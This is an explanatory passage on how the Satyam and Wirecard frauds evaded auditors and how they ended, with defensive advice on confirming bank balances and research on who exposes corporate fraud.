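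The tribunal quashed the bans in September 2019. It found no evidence that the auditors had fabricated anything or colluded with Satyam's managers, according to Outlook Business' *SAT Gives Major Relief To PwC In Satyam Computers’ Audit Case* (2019). But it considered their failure to ask the banks directly to be negligence, according to ABCAUS's *SAT quashed SEBI order debarring Price Waterhouse firms from auditing* (2019). The tribunal also upheld the award for wrongful gain, SCC Online reports. Experts quoted in BloombergQuint's *PW-Satyam Case* thought the tribunal had placed an unreasonable burden of proof on SEBI.

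SEBI appealed, and in November 2019 the Supreme Court of India suspended the tribunal's remarks about SEBI's powers until the next hearing (*Securities and Exchange Board of India versus Price Waterhouse and Co*, 2019). The appeal seems to have still been pending in March 2026, based on the docket in eCourtsIndia's *Securities And Exchange Board Of India vs. M. V. Damania And Co*.

American regulators had jurisdiction because Satyam's shares also traded in New York. In April 2011 the SEC and the PCAOB fined five Indian firms in the Price Waterhouse network a total of $7.5 million. *And then they were three* (The Hindu Business Line, 2018) calls this the largest fine against any registered foreign accounting firm. SEBI quotes the SEC's finding that audit teams throughout these firms "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients and rarely questioned the replies. The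 PCAOB found that the firms lacked a system that could reasonably ensure their staff followed auditing standards.

The SEC's finding reflects very badly on the firms, but it makes collusion at Satyam less likely. If teams auditing other companies also handed over their confirmations, Satyam's auditors could have done the same without colluding with Raju. On this evidence, the tribunal's verdict of negligence is more convincing than Mahalingam's inference. Negligence is also more worrying for anyone who relies on audits, because it would mean Raju could deceive auditors who were not on his side.

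### How it ended

In December 2008 Satyam tried to buy Maytas Infra, a construction company run by Raju's family. The purchase could have hidden the fraud permanently, because Satyam would have appeared to spend its invented cash and would have owned a real business in its place. Investors objected, and Satyam called off the deal.

Within weeks, the World Bank barred Satyam from its contracts for eight years, four independent directors resigned, and the managers postponed the audit for the December quarter, saying they weren't ready. On 23 December an independent director forwarded Gopalakrishnan an email, apparently from a whistleblower, that described how Satyam's founders had used false invoices and overstated the bank balances. The director asked the auditors to bring possible solutions to an audit committee meeting on 29 December, but the meeting never took place.

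SEBI charged that the auditors did nothing about the email. They had fifteen days to act on it before Raju confessed. In the Parmalat case, Bank of America's New York office had taken less than a day to say that an account did not exist. On 7 January Satyam's share price in India fell from about ₹179 to ₹41.

No auditor, bank or regulator uncovered the fraud in the roughly eight years it lasted. The shareholders who stopped the Maytas deal came closest, because the deal was Raju's way out, but they objected to the purchase itself and had no evidence that the cash was false. If Raju had kept quiet, the whistleblower's email might still have led someone to call a bank, but it had not done so by the time he confessed.

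### Keeping a record of who handled each document

Satyam's auditors kept detailed electronic files of the checks they had done. They also needed a record of where each document had been before it reached them. A checker can build one as follows:

1. **Write down the route.** Start with the largest balances. For each document, note who supposedly made it, who carried it, and who could have altered or replaced it on the way. The ₹8.64 crore letter from BNP Paribas came straight from the bank. Anyone in the right office at Satyam could have replaced the ₹468 crore letter.

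2. **Group the documents by who could have changed them.** Satyam's ledger, reconciliations, monthly statements and deposit receipts all belong in one group, along with the letters that came through the company. Agreement within a group counts for very little. A large balance needs support from at least one document outside the company's group.

3. **Ask the issuer about any conflict.** If a letter from the bank and a letter from the company give different figures, rely on the bank's until it explains the other one. Don't add them together without asking.

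4. **Trace computer records to the first entry.** Find out where a real transaction enters the system and where someone could add one later. Draw a random sample of the later additions and look for the work behind them. Read the original system, because an exported spreadsheet is a new document that the company has made.

5. **Ask who else receives the same information.** A clerk who opens the post or files emails may know about a second set of statements. Internal auditors may have written about a mismatch. Ask to see these records even if the managers have already supplied something similar.

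6. **Work back from outside records to the ledger.** Get full statements from the banks and look for every large receipt in the books. This is how a checker could have found the ₹1,425 crore.

7. **Leave unanswered questions open.** If a bank doesn't reply, record that and try again. Another document from the company can't fill the gap, because it belongs to the same group as the balance in doubt.

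## Asking the bank rather than the trustee (Wirecard)

Some of Satyam's banks told the auditors the truth, because the auditors' question had reached them. Wirecard's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), wrote to a trustee, which held the account in its own name. EY could therefore address its letter correctly, post it itself and get a signed reply without the bank ever hearing about it. Parmalat had to trick its auditors into writing to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020), whereas Wirecard only had to give EY the trustee's address.

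### Who moves the money in a card payment

Suppose a customer spends €100 on a website. A *payment service provider* turns the card details into a data record and passes it on so that the customer's bank can take €100 from the account. An *acquirer*, usually a bank, collects the €100 from the card organisation and pays the merchant, minus a fee. If the merchant never delivers the goods and can't pay the customer back, the acquirer has to. It therefore holds back some of the merchant's money for a while as security.

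Wirecard did both jobs for many merchants, using its own bank as the acquirer. For others, it said that partner companies did the work and paid Wirecard for the introduction. EY recorded Wirecard's reasons for using partners in its audit files. A team led by the accountant Martin Wambach later examined those files for a German parliamentary inquiry. Its report, Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), is usually called the Wambach report.

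Wirecard's reasons for using partners were plausible. Some of the merchants sold pornography, gambling or pharmacy products, and others were in countries where Wirecard's bank had no licence. Visa supervised acquirers by region, and EY noted that Visa was more lenient about adult content in Asia. Wirecard could lose its Visa licence if it handled too many such merchants itself, and it didn't want its name on contracts with them. So it had no merchant contracts of its own to show an auditor, and Wambach's team found no contracts between the partners and the merchants in EY's files.

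In 2014 the partner business supplied half of Wirecard's revenue and three-quarters of its operating profit before depreciation. By 2015 the main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore.

### Why the profits never arrived

Under the contracts, a partner collected the merchants' fees, kept its own share and owed Wirecard the rest after six to nine months. But Wirecard had also promised to cover the partner's losses, and had to put up security. This consisted of a cash deposit, which in Al Alam's case began at €10 million and later rose to €20 million, plus 33% of what customers had paid in advance over the past year for things such as subscriptions. Wirecard and the partners relabelled the partners' debt as security, rather than sending the money to Wirecard and back.

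The faster the business grew, the less cash Wirecard could expect. Let $V$ be last year's payments through a partner, all of them made in advance, let $g$ be the growth since then, and let $f$ be Wirecard's fee as a share of payments after the partner's cut. This year's fees come to $f(1+g)V$, and the partner can demand extra security of $0.33gV$. The security swallows all the fees if

$$g \ge \frac{f}{0.33 - f}.$$

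According to the *Financial Times*, €4.2 billion of payments through the Dubai partner in 2016 earned Wirecard €173 million, which makes $f$ about 0.041. At that rate, growth of 14% a year would have been enough to prevent any of the money from reaching Wirecard. If customers had made only half the payments in advance, the growth needed would have been 33%. A successful partner business could therefore report large profits for years and hand over almost no money.

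The weak point in this story was the lack of evidence for the risk that the security was meant to cover. EY noted that no partner had defaulted from 2011 to 2013 and that the managers saw no liability risks in 2014. The sentence about the managers then reappeared unchanged in the files for every year up to 2018. A company with that record would normally press its partners to accept less security, but Wirecard kept providing more.

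### A balance with no transactions behind it

At first the security was only a claim on the partners. Later, Wirecard's books showed it as cash that the partners had supposedly paid into escrow accounts, which a trustee managed at a bank in Singapore. The trustee was the bank's customer, and Wirecard had at most an economic interest in the money.

KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) gives the best description of how Wirecard accounted for these balances. Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned it from KPMG, a rival of Wirecard's auditor. Every quarter the trustee sent a letter with a single balance for each Wirecard company and no list of payments. Wirecard's accountants then changed the ledger to match the new figure.

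KPMG found no difference between the ledger and the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY. A difference was hardly possible, since the accountants had copied one set of figures from the other. The two would agree just as often if the money was invented as if it was real, so the likelihood ratio in the earlier formula was 1.

These letters were the only evidence for about €1 billion of payments from 2016 to 2018. In the same years, the partners paid only €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, where KPMG could check the statements. That was about 8% of everything they had supposedly paid.

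### What EY accepted

EY gave Wirecard clean audit opinions for almost a decade, as The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* notes. The main evidence for the partner business and the escrow accounts changed over time:

| When | What EY relied on | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit for 2014 | Confirmations of €128.4 million that three partners owed | The partners |
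| March 2016 | A signed description of how the partner business worked | Wirecard's finance chief and chief accountant |
| March 2016 | A statement that the trustee held the cash | The trustee, who had first said something different |
| 2016 to 2018 | Documents and screenshots for the Singapore account | The trustee and Wirecard |
| March 2020 | Letters in the names of two Philippine banks | Apparently the banks |

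The 2014 confirmations matched Wirecard's books exactly. EY also looked for actual payments and found that €23 million had arrived for PayEasy's account on 30 December 2014. The sender was a different company, in Singapore. An auditor wrote that the payer was an unknown third party, and the file contains no further work on it.

In March 2015, EY's forensic team asked a colleague in Manila to find PayEasy. The colleague went to the address Wirecard had supplied and learned that PayEasy had moved out. The website didn't work, the phone was always busy, and the latest filing in the company register dated from 2011. On the morning the last of this news reached Germany, someone who signed as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, with an explanation for the gaps in the register. Marsalek forwarded the email to Wirecard's finance chief, who forwarded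 it to EY. EY's forensic memo ended with no objections, even though the explanation had come through its client.

A year later, ten experienced EY accountants prepared or approved the memorandum on the partner business. Wambach's team thought the accountants had understood the business very well and had recorded its oddities in detail. But they relied largely on what Wirecard's managers and the partners had told them for the claim that Wirecard controlled the merchant relationships, and having more EY accountants review the memorandum could not make that evidence more independent.

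In the same month, a director of Citadelle, the Singapore trustee, almost exposed the fraud. *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), an *Irish Times* article carrying *Financial Times* reporting, says that people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate their stories. The director made a statement that Wirecard's managers had to scramble to explain, then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. Having heard two versions from the same person, EY had strong reason to ask someone else, most obviously the bank.

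The bank was Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation (OCBC), where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. People with first-hand knowledge said EY did not check the balances directly with OCBC between 2016 and 2018, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY has pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws, which might explain a refusal by OCBC but don't explain why EY didn't ask. The trustee was the account holder and could have authorised the bank to answer. If the trustee had declined to do so, EY would have learned something important about the money.

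Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard* reports Wambach's wider conclusion that EY got its evidence from Wirecard's own statements, not from neutral parties such as banks. His team worked only from the written files and treated anything undocumented as not done, so it may have missed checks that EY made but didn't record.

### The reporters and their sources

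The *Financial Times* first described serious inconsistencies at Wirecard in April 2015, in a series called "House of Wirecard". *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), a dissenting opinion by the AfD, a party in the German parliament, complains that the German authorities did not follow up these reports properly. Investors were not put off either, and in 2018 Wirecard's shares passed €190 and the company replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies.

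From January 2019 the newspaper had inside sources and internal documents. It first reported backdated contracts and inflated revenue in Singapore. In April it described a July 2017 spreadsheet, made by a member of Wirecard's accounting team, which showed that three partners had contributed 95% of the group's 2016 operating profit before depreciation. One whistleblower said that the business booked through Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary seemed to have no matching cash flow.

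The reporters also tested whether customers existed by contacting 34 whose payments, according to the documents, had gone through the Dubai partner. Eight had shut down before the period in which Wirecard recorded sales to them, and 15 others had never heard of the partner. Wirecard answered that each name was only a label for a group of hundreds of real merchants. Whistleblowers who had worked in several of its offices knew of no such practice.

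When the *Financial Times* asked about the trustee in December 2019, Wirecard replied that "such trust accounts are held in the name of Wirecard" and that it could access the money at any time. Anyone with a bank statement could have tested both claims, and KPMG was already asking for one.

### What KPMG asked for

The supervisory board engaged KPMG on 31 October 2019 to investigate the newspaper's allegations. Unlike an ordinary auditor, KPMG wanted to follow transactions back to their origin. It did not get very far:

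| KPMG asked for | What it received |
|---|---|
| Statements or a confirmation from the Singapore bank | Nothing |
| Card transaction data for 2016 to 2018 | Nothing |
| The partners' contracts with merchants | Nothing |
| The real names behind the 34 labels | Nothing for 2016 to 2018, and a list for 2019 |
| Bank statements from the Philippines | Electronic copies that did not mention Wirecard |
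| Confirmations from the Philippine banks' central offices | Nothing by the time it reported |

The first gap arose because the trustee had resigned in the last quarter of 2019, the same quarter in which KPMG began work. Wirecard said the trustee no longer answered inquiries. On the trustee's recommendation, Wirecard moved the trusteeship to an Asian law firm. KPMG found no evidence that Wirecard had checked whether either trustee was reliable. The board resolution appointing the law firm is dated 20 February 2020, about three months after the move.

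The money supposedly moved too. KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), the German original, disguises the banks' names but places the old bank in Singapore and the two new ones in the Philippines. The law firm had two accounts at each new bank. Each account opened with €1,000 in early December and received one large sum on 16 December. KPMG could not tell from the statements where these sums had come from. That should have made the Singapore bank, OCBC, more useful to ask, because it would have had a record of the money leaving if the money was real.

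On 4 March 2020 KPMG's investigators visited the Philippine banks. A branch employee at one bank told them that the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard. Letters addressed to EY followed on 16 and 17 March, naming Wirecard companies as the economic owners of the money. KPMG had only scans of these letters. It noticed that one bank's letter put the balance of each account €1,000 lower than the statements did. KPMG was told that the bank had left out the €1,000 because this opening deposit belonged to the law firm and only the rest belonged to Wirecard.

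KPMG still wanted each bank's central office to confirm the balances to it directly, although a real branch, a helpful employee, two letters and an explanation for a tiny discrepancy could easily have satisfied an investigator. It chose the central offices because they were neutral and responsible for such inquiries. The pandemic delayed their answers, and KPMG reported that it could not yet judge whether the letters were reliable.

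KPMG was less cautious about the data Wirecard supplied in April, which comprised more than 200 million records of card payments for December 2019 from 863 merchant accounts. The totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and KPMG said it had so far found no reason for significant doubt about the data's authenticity. But the records came from Wirecard's own platform and the statements from its partners, so the match showed mainly that someone had kept the two consistent. KPMG planned to compare the data with payments into the accounts and to write to a sample of the merchants, either of which would have provided better evidence than the records themselves.

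### Why "could not verify" did not end the fraud

KPMG's report is dated 27 April 2020, seven weeks before the fraud collapsed. KPMG's central finding on the partner business was that it could not say whether the revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. It called this an "obstacle to the investigation".

The wording let Wirecard interpret the findings in its favour. Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit* reports that the company blamed the pandemic for late documents and said that third parties controlled most of the missing data. On 3 May, Wirecard published *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), which claimed that the revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. It cited the contracts and the confirmations from partners and trustees, material that KPMG had already judged insufficient. According to the payments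 news site PYMNTS, EY also objected to KPMG's report, warning Wirecard that the report lacked context about the partner business and could mislead readers.

KPMG was right not to call the revenues fictitious, because it had no proof, but it could have given more weight to the pattern of missing and late evidence. An honest company might lose touch with one trustee or have one difficult partner. At Wirecard, the trustee, all three partners and the company's own archive failed to supply anything an outsider could check, and some documents arrived only days before the deadline. Most of these failures are less likely at an honest company than at a fraudulent one, so together they were evidence that the revenues were fictitious.

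Readers could also dismiss "could not verify" because it had no automatic consequences, since KPMG was not giving an audit opinion. EY was the auditor, and Wirecard could not publish its 2019 accounts with a clean opinion until EY was satisfied about the cash. When EY finally decided it was not satisfied, the company collapsed within a week because of the same lack of evidence.

### June 2020

On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, and that there were signs of spurious confirmations. PYMNTS reports that the two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said the money had never entered the country. The Philippine central bank said the same. On 22 June Wirecard conceded the money probably did not exist. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, dates the announcement that the money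 was missing to 22 June. Police arrested Markus Braun, the chief executive, the same week, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

The banks' denial also means that somebody at a real branch gave KPMG false information in March by saying that the branch held money for Wirecard. The employee may have lied or just repeated what someone else had said. Suspicion later fell on bank staff over the forged documents too. So a checker can reach the right custodian and still get a false answer by asking the wrong person there. KPMG was right to insist on hearing from the central offices, and this came closer than anything else in its investigation to exposing the fraud.

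### Braun's defence

Braun denies taking part in any fraud. He says the partner business was real and very profitable, and that Marsalek and others diverted the profits without his knowledge. Marsalek disappeared in 2020 and is still a fugitive. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Braun still said Marsalek had deceived him.

If Braun were right, the business should have left traces outside Wirecard. Merchants would have received money, and card organisations and acquiring banks would have records of the payments. Wirecard's insolvency administrator looked into the partner business and concluded that it probably did not exist.

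The judges in Munich appear to agree. On 14 September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said the court had found no sign at all that the partner business was real, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. He said extensive investigation had found no sign of embezzlement either, and called Braun's theory speculation. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager on trial with Braun, is the chief prosecution witness and has confirmed the main points of the charges.

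These remarks came before the verdict, which the court has scheduled for 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports. In separate civil proceedings, the Munich Regional Court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they greatly overstated its assets. That court did not need to decide whether particular Asian bank confirmations were forged or whether the partner business was real, BTW Media notes.

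An auditor would not have needed to decide whether the business was invented or Marsalek had stolen the proceeds. The accounts held no money in either case, so a truthful answer from the bank would have exposed the shortfall.

### Reaching the bank

The checker should first find out whose name is on the account. If the account is in a trustee's name, a letter from the trustee shows only what the trustee is willing to sign. The checker should have the trustee authorise the bank to answer, then write directly to the bank at an address that neither the trustee nor the company supplied.

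The auditor should use the letter to ask for more than a balance. At Wirecard, it would have been useful to ask who owned the account, whether anyone else had a claim on the money, what restrictions applied and what payments had gone in and out. A list of payments is much harder to fake consistently than a quarterly balance, because the auditor can compare it with the partners' own bank records. If the money has recently moved, the auditor should send the same letter to both the old bank and the new one.

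A checker who gets an answer from a branch employee needs a second one from the head office or the department that handles confirmations. With the invented numbers used earlier for a bank's reply, a 10% chance that the forger controls whoever answers lowers the likelihood ratio from 19.6 to 7. If the checker also asks a second office, and the chance that the forger controls both is only 1%, two matching answers raise the ratio to about 17. This works only if the checker chooses the second office. If the first employee forwards the question to a colleague, the forger may control both replies.

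### Moving some of the money

With a test transfer, the checker doesn't have to trust anyone's description of the account. The checker names an amount and a date, and the company has that amount sent from the account to one the checker can see. Nobody can send money they don't have, even with convincing paperwork.

But forgers may be able to borrow the money. If a forger can raise an amount $C$ at short notice, they will pass any test that requires less than $C$. Wirecard's partners did make some payments, including €23 million in December 2014 and €85 million over the three years that KPMG studied. Two partners paid all of the €85 million, and in 2018 Wirecard gave those two partners unsecured credit lines of €150 million and €100 million. Nobody has shown that Wirecard was receiving its own money back, but it could have been, much as ZZZZ Best paid its own bills through its accomplices.

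Where the payment came from therefore matters as much as whether it arrived. In 2018 Wirecard received €50 million that supposedly came from one of the escrow accounts. When KPMG looked into this payment, Stephan von Erffa, the chief accountant, forged documents about it, according to *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022), a press report reposted by amediadragon. He denied any part in the wider fraud. The checker should have the sending bank identify the account the money left, rather than accept the company's paperwork.

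The amount transferred should be large compared with what the company could borrow. For a claimed €1.9 billion, a €50 million transfer would have shown very little, while a €1 billion transfer would have been extremely hard to fake. If there are several accounts, the company should transfer money out of all of them on the same day. Otherwise, it could use the same borrowed money to pass each test in turn. The company should get little notice, for the same reason that an auditor should collect files immediately.

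A company with real money might still object to moving it. Wirecard's cash was supposedly security for its partners, and KPMG found that withdrawing it would have incurred a penalty and, in 2016, would have required a partner's consent. Those restrictions are a fair reason not to move €1 billion for an auditor, but a company that cites them shouldn't report the money to investors as cash, which implies free access to it. KPMG doubted for this reason that Wirecard's accounts had classified the money correctly.

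### When the answer is no

EY once threatened Wirecard with a qualified opinion, which would have warned investors that it was not fully satisfied with the accounts. In 2016 a partner at EY's Indian firm reported allegations that Wirecard's senior managers had a hidden interest in an Indian company Wirecard had bought, and that someone was inflating its sales. Wirecard's finance chief offered to disclose his own finances, then withdrew the offer four days later. For months, EY's forensic team could not get usable transaction data. On 29 March 2017, EY told Wirecard that it would qualify its opinion unless it got proper answers to more than 20 questions, most of them related to these allegations.

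A week later EY signed a clean opinion. The forensic team had found signs of inflated profits at the Indian company and had been unable to finish its work on the other allegations. Rödl & Partner found little new evidence in the files beyond spoken and written assurances from the managers, some of whom were the subject of the allegations. EY had correctly treated the missing answers as a problem, but then resolved it by accepting a signed statement from the people causing it.

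Before making a request, a checker should set a deadline and tell the company that the balance will count as unsupported if no answer arrives by then. If the company blames a trustee or a partner, the checker can ask to see the contract. A company that places a billion euros with a trustee can insist on the right to have its auditor ask the bank, and if it never did, that is worth reporting too. The checker should also record each refusal and its reason, and compare the reasons. Wirecard told the *Financial Times* that the accounts were in its own name, while the statements it gave KPMG showed only the trustee's name.

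## How long the forgeries lasted and what ended them

EY accepted the Singapore trustee's word for three years, but the Philippine bank letters that finally failed were only three months old. Popular accounts of a fraud tend to give one duration, which hides differences like this. It helps to measure three things separately:

- *Scheme length* is the time from the first false entry to public exposure.
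- *Forgery life* is the time from a forged document's first use on an outsider to its rejection.
- *Answer time* is the time from the first question put directly to the true custodian to its reply.

Parmalat's false accounting ran for eight to fifteen years, but the forged Bank of America letter lasted only nine months. The first time anyone is known to have asked the bank about it, the New York office took less than a day to say that the account did not exist. The length of the fraud is therefore not evidence that the forgery could withstand years of checks.

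Even nine months overstates how good the forged letter was. Auditors usually confirm a year-end balance once a year, so a letter that passes in March may not be checked again until the following spring. How long a forgery lasts therefore mostly reflects how long it went before its next real test.

The table below gives the forgery life of the document, or set of documents, with the clearest dates in each case. "Inferred" marks a length worked out from other events, and "disputed" marks one on which the sources or the parties disagree.

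| Company | Scheme length | Forgery life | Answer time | Breaking source | Who prompted the question | Contrary evidence available earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Funding | 7 to 9 years (start disputed) | About 2 years, for policy files (inferred) | Same day | Ronald Secrist, a former officer | Secrist, whose tip brought in the Illinois examiners | Two prospectuses with different sales for 1966; a loan total that failed an auditor's sum in the 1970 audit |
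| ZZZZ Best | A little over 2 years | 4 to 6 months, for the San Diego contract (inferred) | No known question to an insurer or owner | Robin Swanson's card records | Nobody | A contract for 6.5 times the building's floor area; Norman Rothberg's allegation |
| Parmalat | 8 to 15 years (start disputed) | 9 months, from the date on the bank letter (inferred) | Within a day, according to one unnamed official | Bank of America | Consob, the market regulator | A query from Deloitte's Maltese office in March 2003; the finance chief's €14 billion debt estimate in October |
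| Satyam | About 8 years | Up to 8 years, for bank papers (inferred) | Unknown | None; the chairman confessed | Nobody | Letters sent directly by banks from June 2007 |
| Wirecard | 2½ to 5½ years, or more (disputed) | 3 months, for the Philippine letters | Unknown; no head office had replied to KPMG by 27 April 2020 | The Philippine banks | The *Financial Times* and its sources, through KPMG | Press reports from 2015; the trustee's change of story in March 2016 |

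The starting dates are the least certain entries. For Equity Funding, Robertson thought the false bookkeeping might have begun in 1964 but was almost certain of it only from 1966. Wirecard's shorter figure counts from the end of 2017, the first year whose accounts a court has declared void. The longer figure assumes that the balances Wirecard's partners confirmed for 2014 were already false, though Markus Braun still says the partner business was real. The eight-year figure for Satyam's forged bank papers assumes that staff were showing them to auditors from the first false balance in 2001.

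The forgery column does not include the Singapore trustee's letters because the trustee did sign them. The letters were false, but examining the signatures would not have shown that.

### What ended each fraud

A fraud like this might end because someone asks the true custodian, someone gives a tip, or the company runs out of real cash. One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether the fraud would have ended at about the same time without each event.

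For Equity Funding the tip is the best explanation, since trading in the shares had already stopped when the Chicago bank answered.

The company could probably have carried on for a while if the banks had kept lending, so a shortage of cash may not explain why the fraud ended when it did. It had borrowed only $50.5 million under a $75 million agreement with four banks, and it was about to publish an annual report showing a profit of $22.6 million. Cash would still have become a problem, because the invented policies had to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, and Robertson expected this to bring the fraud down eventually.

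ZZZZ Best began to collapse because of an outsider's documents, and it finally failed for lack of cash. The KeyServ purchase would probably have closed without Swanson's papers and the article that followed. The company lasted five weeks after the purchase fell through. The custodian explanation doesn't apply here, since no one is known to have asked an insurer whether it was paying for the repairs.

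Parmalat's late bond repayment had already shown that the company was short of cash when Bank of America denied that the account existed. The bank's denial proved the fraud. Parmalat might have survived a little longer without that denial, but it could not have lasted long because it owed €10 billion or more and had almost no cash.

The Satyam fraud ended when Ramalinga Raju confessed, which counts against the idea that checking eventually catches these frauds. There had been a tip, but it had led to no known check by then.

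A shortage of cash better explains why Satyam's fraud ended. By Raju's figures, the company had about ₹321 crore of real money on 30 September 2008, while its true costs for the quarter ending that day were about ₹2,051 crore. Even after the hidden borrowing, it had enough to cover roughly two weeks of costs. Raju confessed three weeks after the Maytas purchase failed. His reasons are still partly a guess, because he could have tried to borrow more.

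Exposing the fraud at Wirecard required both a tip and a question to the custodian, because the whistleblowers' allegations led to KPMG's investigation and KPMG insisted on hearing from the banks. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after announcing that EY would not accept the balances, so the exposure seems to have caused its lack of cash rather than the other way around.

None of the five collapses began with a routine question to a custodian. People asked the bank only after a tip, a newspaper article or a late payment made them suspicious.

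### Did the truth take only days?

The evidence is mixed on whether the forgeries lasted for years because nobody asked the right party, and on whether the answer came within days once somebody did.

Only the Equity Funding and Parmalat cases include a fast, dated answer, and the circumstances were unusual in both. In the Equity Funding case, Illinois examiners went to the Chicago bank in person. In the Parmalat case, a Bank of America employee phoned colleagues about a client whose troubles were already in the newspapers. An auditor who sends an ordinary letter might wait much longer for an answer.

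Satyam's auditors received fewer than half of the direct replies they were due from the deposit banks, although some requests may never have reached the banks because Satyam itself sent them. KPMG was still waiting to hear from the Philippine banks' head offices nearly eight weeks after its investigators visited the banks. The pandemic explains some of that delay, but a checker may still have to wait more than a few days for a reply.

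A quick answer can also fail to expose a fraud. On 26 March 1973 the SEC's Los Angeles office phoned Haskins & Sells, which had audited Equity Funding's insurer until 1971. According to Garrett, three conversations that day produced nothing to support the rumours. In the Philippines, a branch employee gave KPMG an immediate but incorrect answer.

Satyam's forged papers went unexposed for about 18 months after the first letters arrived directly from banks. BNP Paribas told the auditors what it held, and they added its figure to a forged one. This is also evidence against the idea that the forgeries lasted because nobody asked the banks.

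At Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard, a bank could have exposed the false balance at least one annual audit before the company collapsed. Most of the delay happened because people didn't ask the bank, or didn't follow up when its answer conflicted with the company's papers.

### How other frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, runs a survey every two years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, investigators described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, which came from 143 countries and territories.

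Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. External audits exposed 3% at most, and confessions about 1%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Financial statement frauds lasted 24 months.

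ZZZZ Best is close to that last figure, but most of the others are not. Only 5% of the ACFE's cases lasted more than five years, while Equity Funding, Parmalat and Satyam all did. The chance that five cases drawn at random from the survey would include at least three that long is about 1 in 860. Financial statement frauds do run longer than most, which raises that chance somewhat, but these five are clearly not typical.

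The survey also mostly covers a different kind of crime. It includes only frauds that people committed against their own employer, and 90% of the cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's property, while 6% involved financial statement fraud. Of the respondents, 59% investigated fraud inside a single organisation and only 2% were mainly external auditors, so the survey may miss some frauds that auditors found.

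Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied companies more like these five. They started with 2,171 US class actions (lawsuits on behalf of a group of shareholders) from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Further exclusions left 216 alleged frauds. They searched the press, finding about 800 articles per case, and tried to identify whose actions first led to the exposure.

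In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees accounted for 17% of these and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, for 14.5%. Journalists and industry regulators each accounted for 13%, auditors for 10.5% and the SEC for 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%. That fits ZZZZ Best and Wirecard, where newspapers did much to expose the fraud.

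No commercial bank was the first to expose any of the 152 frauds, which is consistent with what happened at Parmalat. A bank can easily know what it holds for a client without knowing what the client has told investors, so someone has to ask the bank.

The ACFE's 43% for tips and Dyck and colleagues' 17% for employees are closer than they look. Only 55% of the ACFE's tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed roughly 24% of its cases. The 17% is also probably too low, because a fraud that an employee secretly revealed to a reporter would have counted as a journalist's discovery.

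Deciding who exposed a fraud first also takes judgement. The researchers credited the exposure of Enron, the American energy company, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. Choosing between Swanson and Rothberg at ZZZZ Best poses a similar problem. Satyam would not be among the 152, because its own chairman revealed the fraud.

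People who could expose a fraud often have good reason not to. Half of the auditors who exposed one lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out in some other way. Among employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to different duties. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. These pressures may help explain why no tip ended the fraud at Parmalat, even though as many as 300 people there knew about the double billing.

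### The frauds that nobody exposed

All of this evidence comes from exposed frauds. Dyck and colleagues point out that their sample leaves out frauds that were never caught and those caught too early to become public.

Suppose 100 companies each invent a bank balance. At 80 of them, the auditor writes to the bank and stops the fraud before the accounts are published. At the other 20, the auditor accepts a letter from the company, and the fraud grows for eight years until an employee's tip exposes it. Someone who studies famous frauds will see only those 20 and find that tips exposed all of them and auditors' letters to banks exposed none, even though those letters stopped four times as many frauds as tips did.

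The five cases therefore can't show how well asking the bank works. That would require comparing false balances that auditors checked with the bank to ones they didn't, but a fraud stopped by a bank's reply in its first year rarely becomes famous. The five cases also can't show how long a forged document usually lasts or what share of forged documents get past auditors.

Some frauds also end without being detected. If ZZZZ Best had bought KeyServ and Satyam had bought Maytas, their frauds might never have been discovered.

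*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) tries to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, after the accounting scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and reporters and short sellers began looking at them more closely. Nobody had expected these changes, so companies already committing fraud could not stop in advance.

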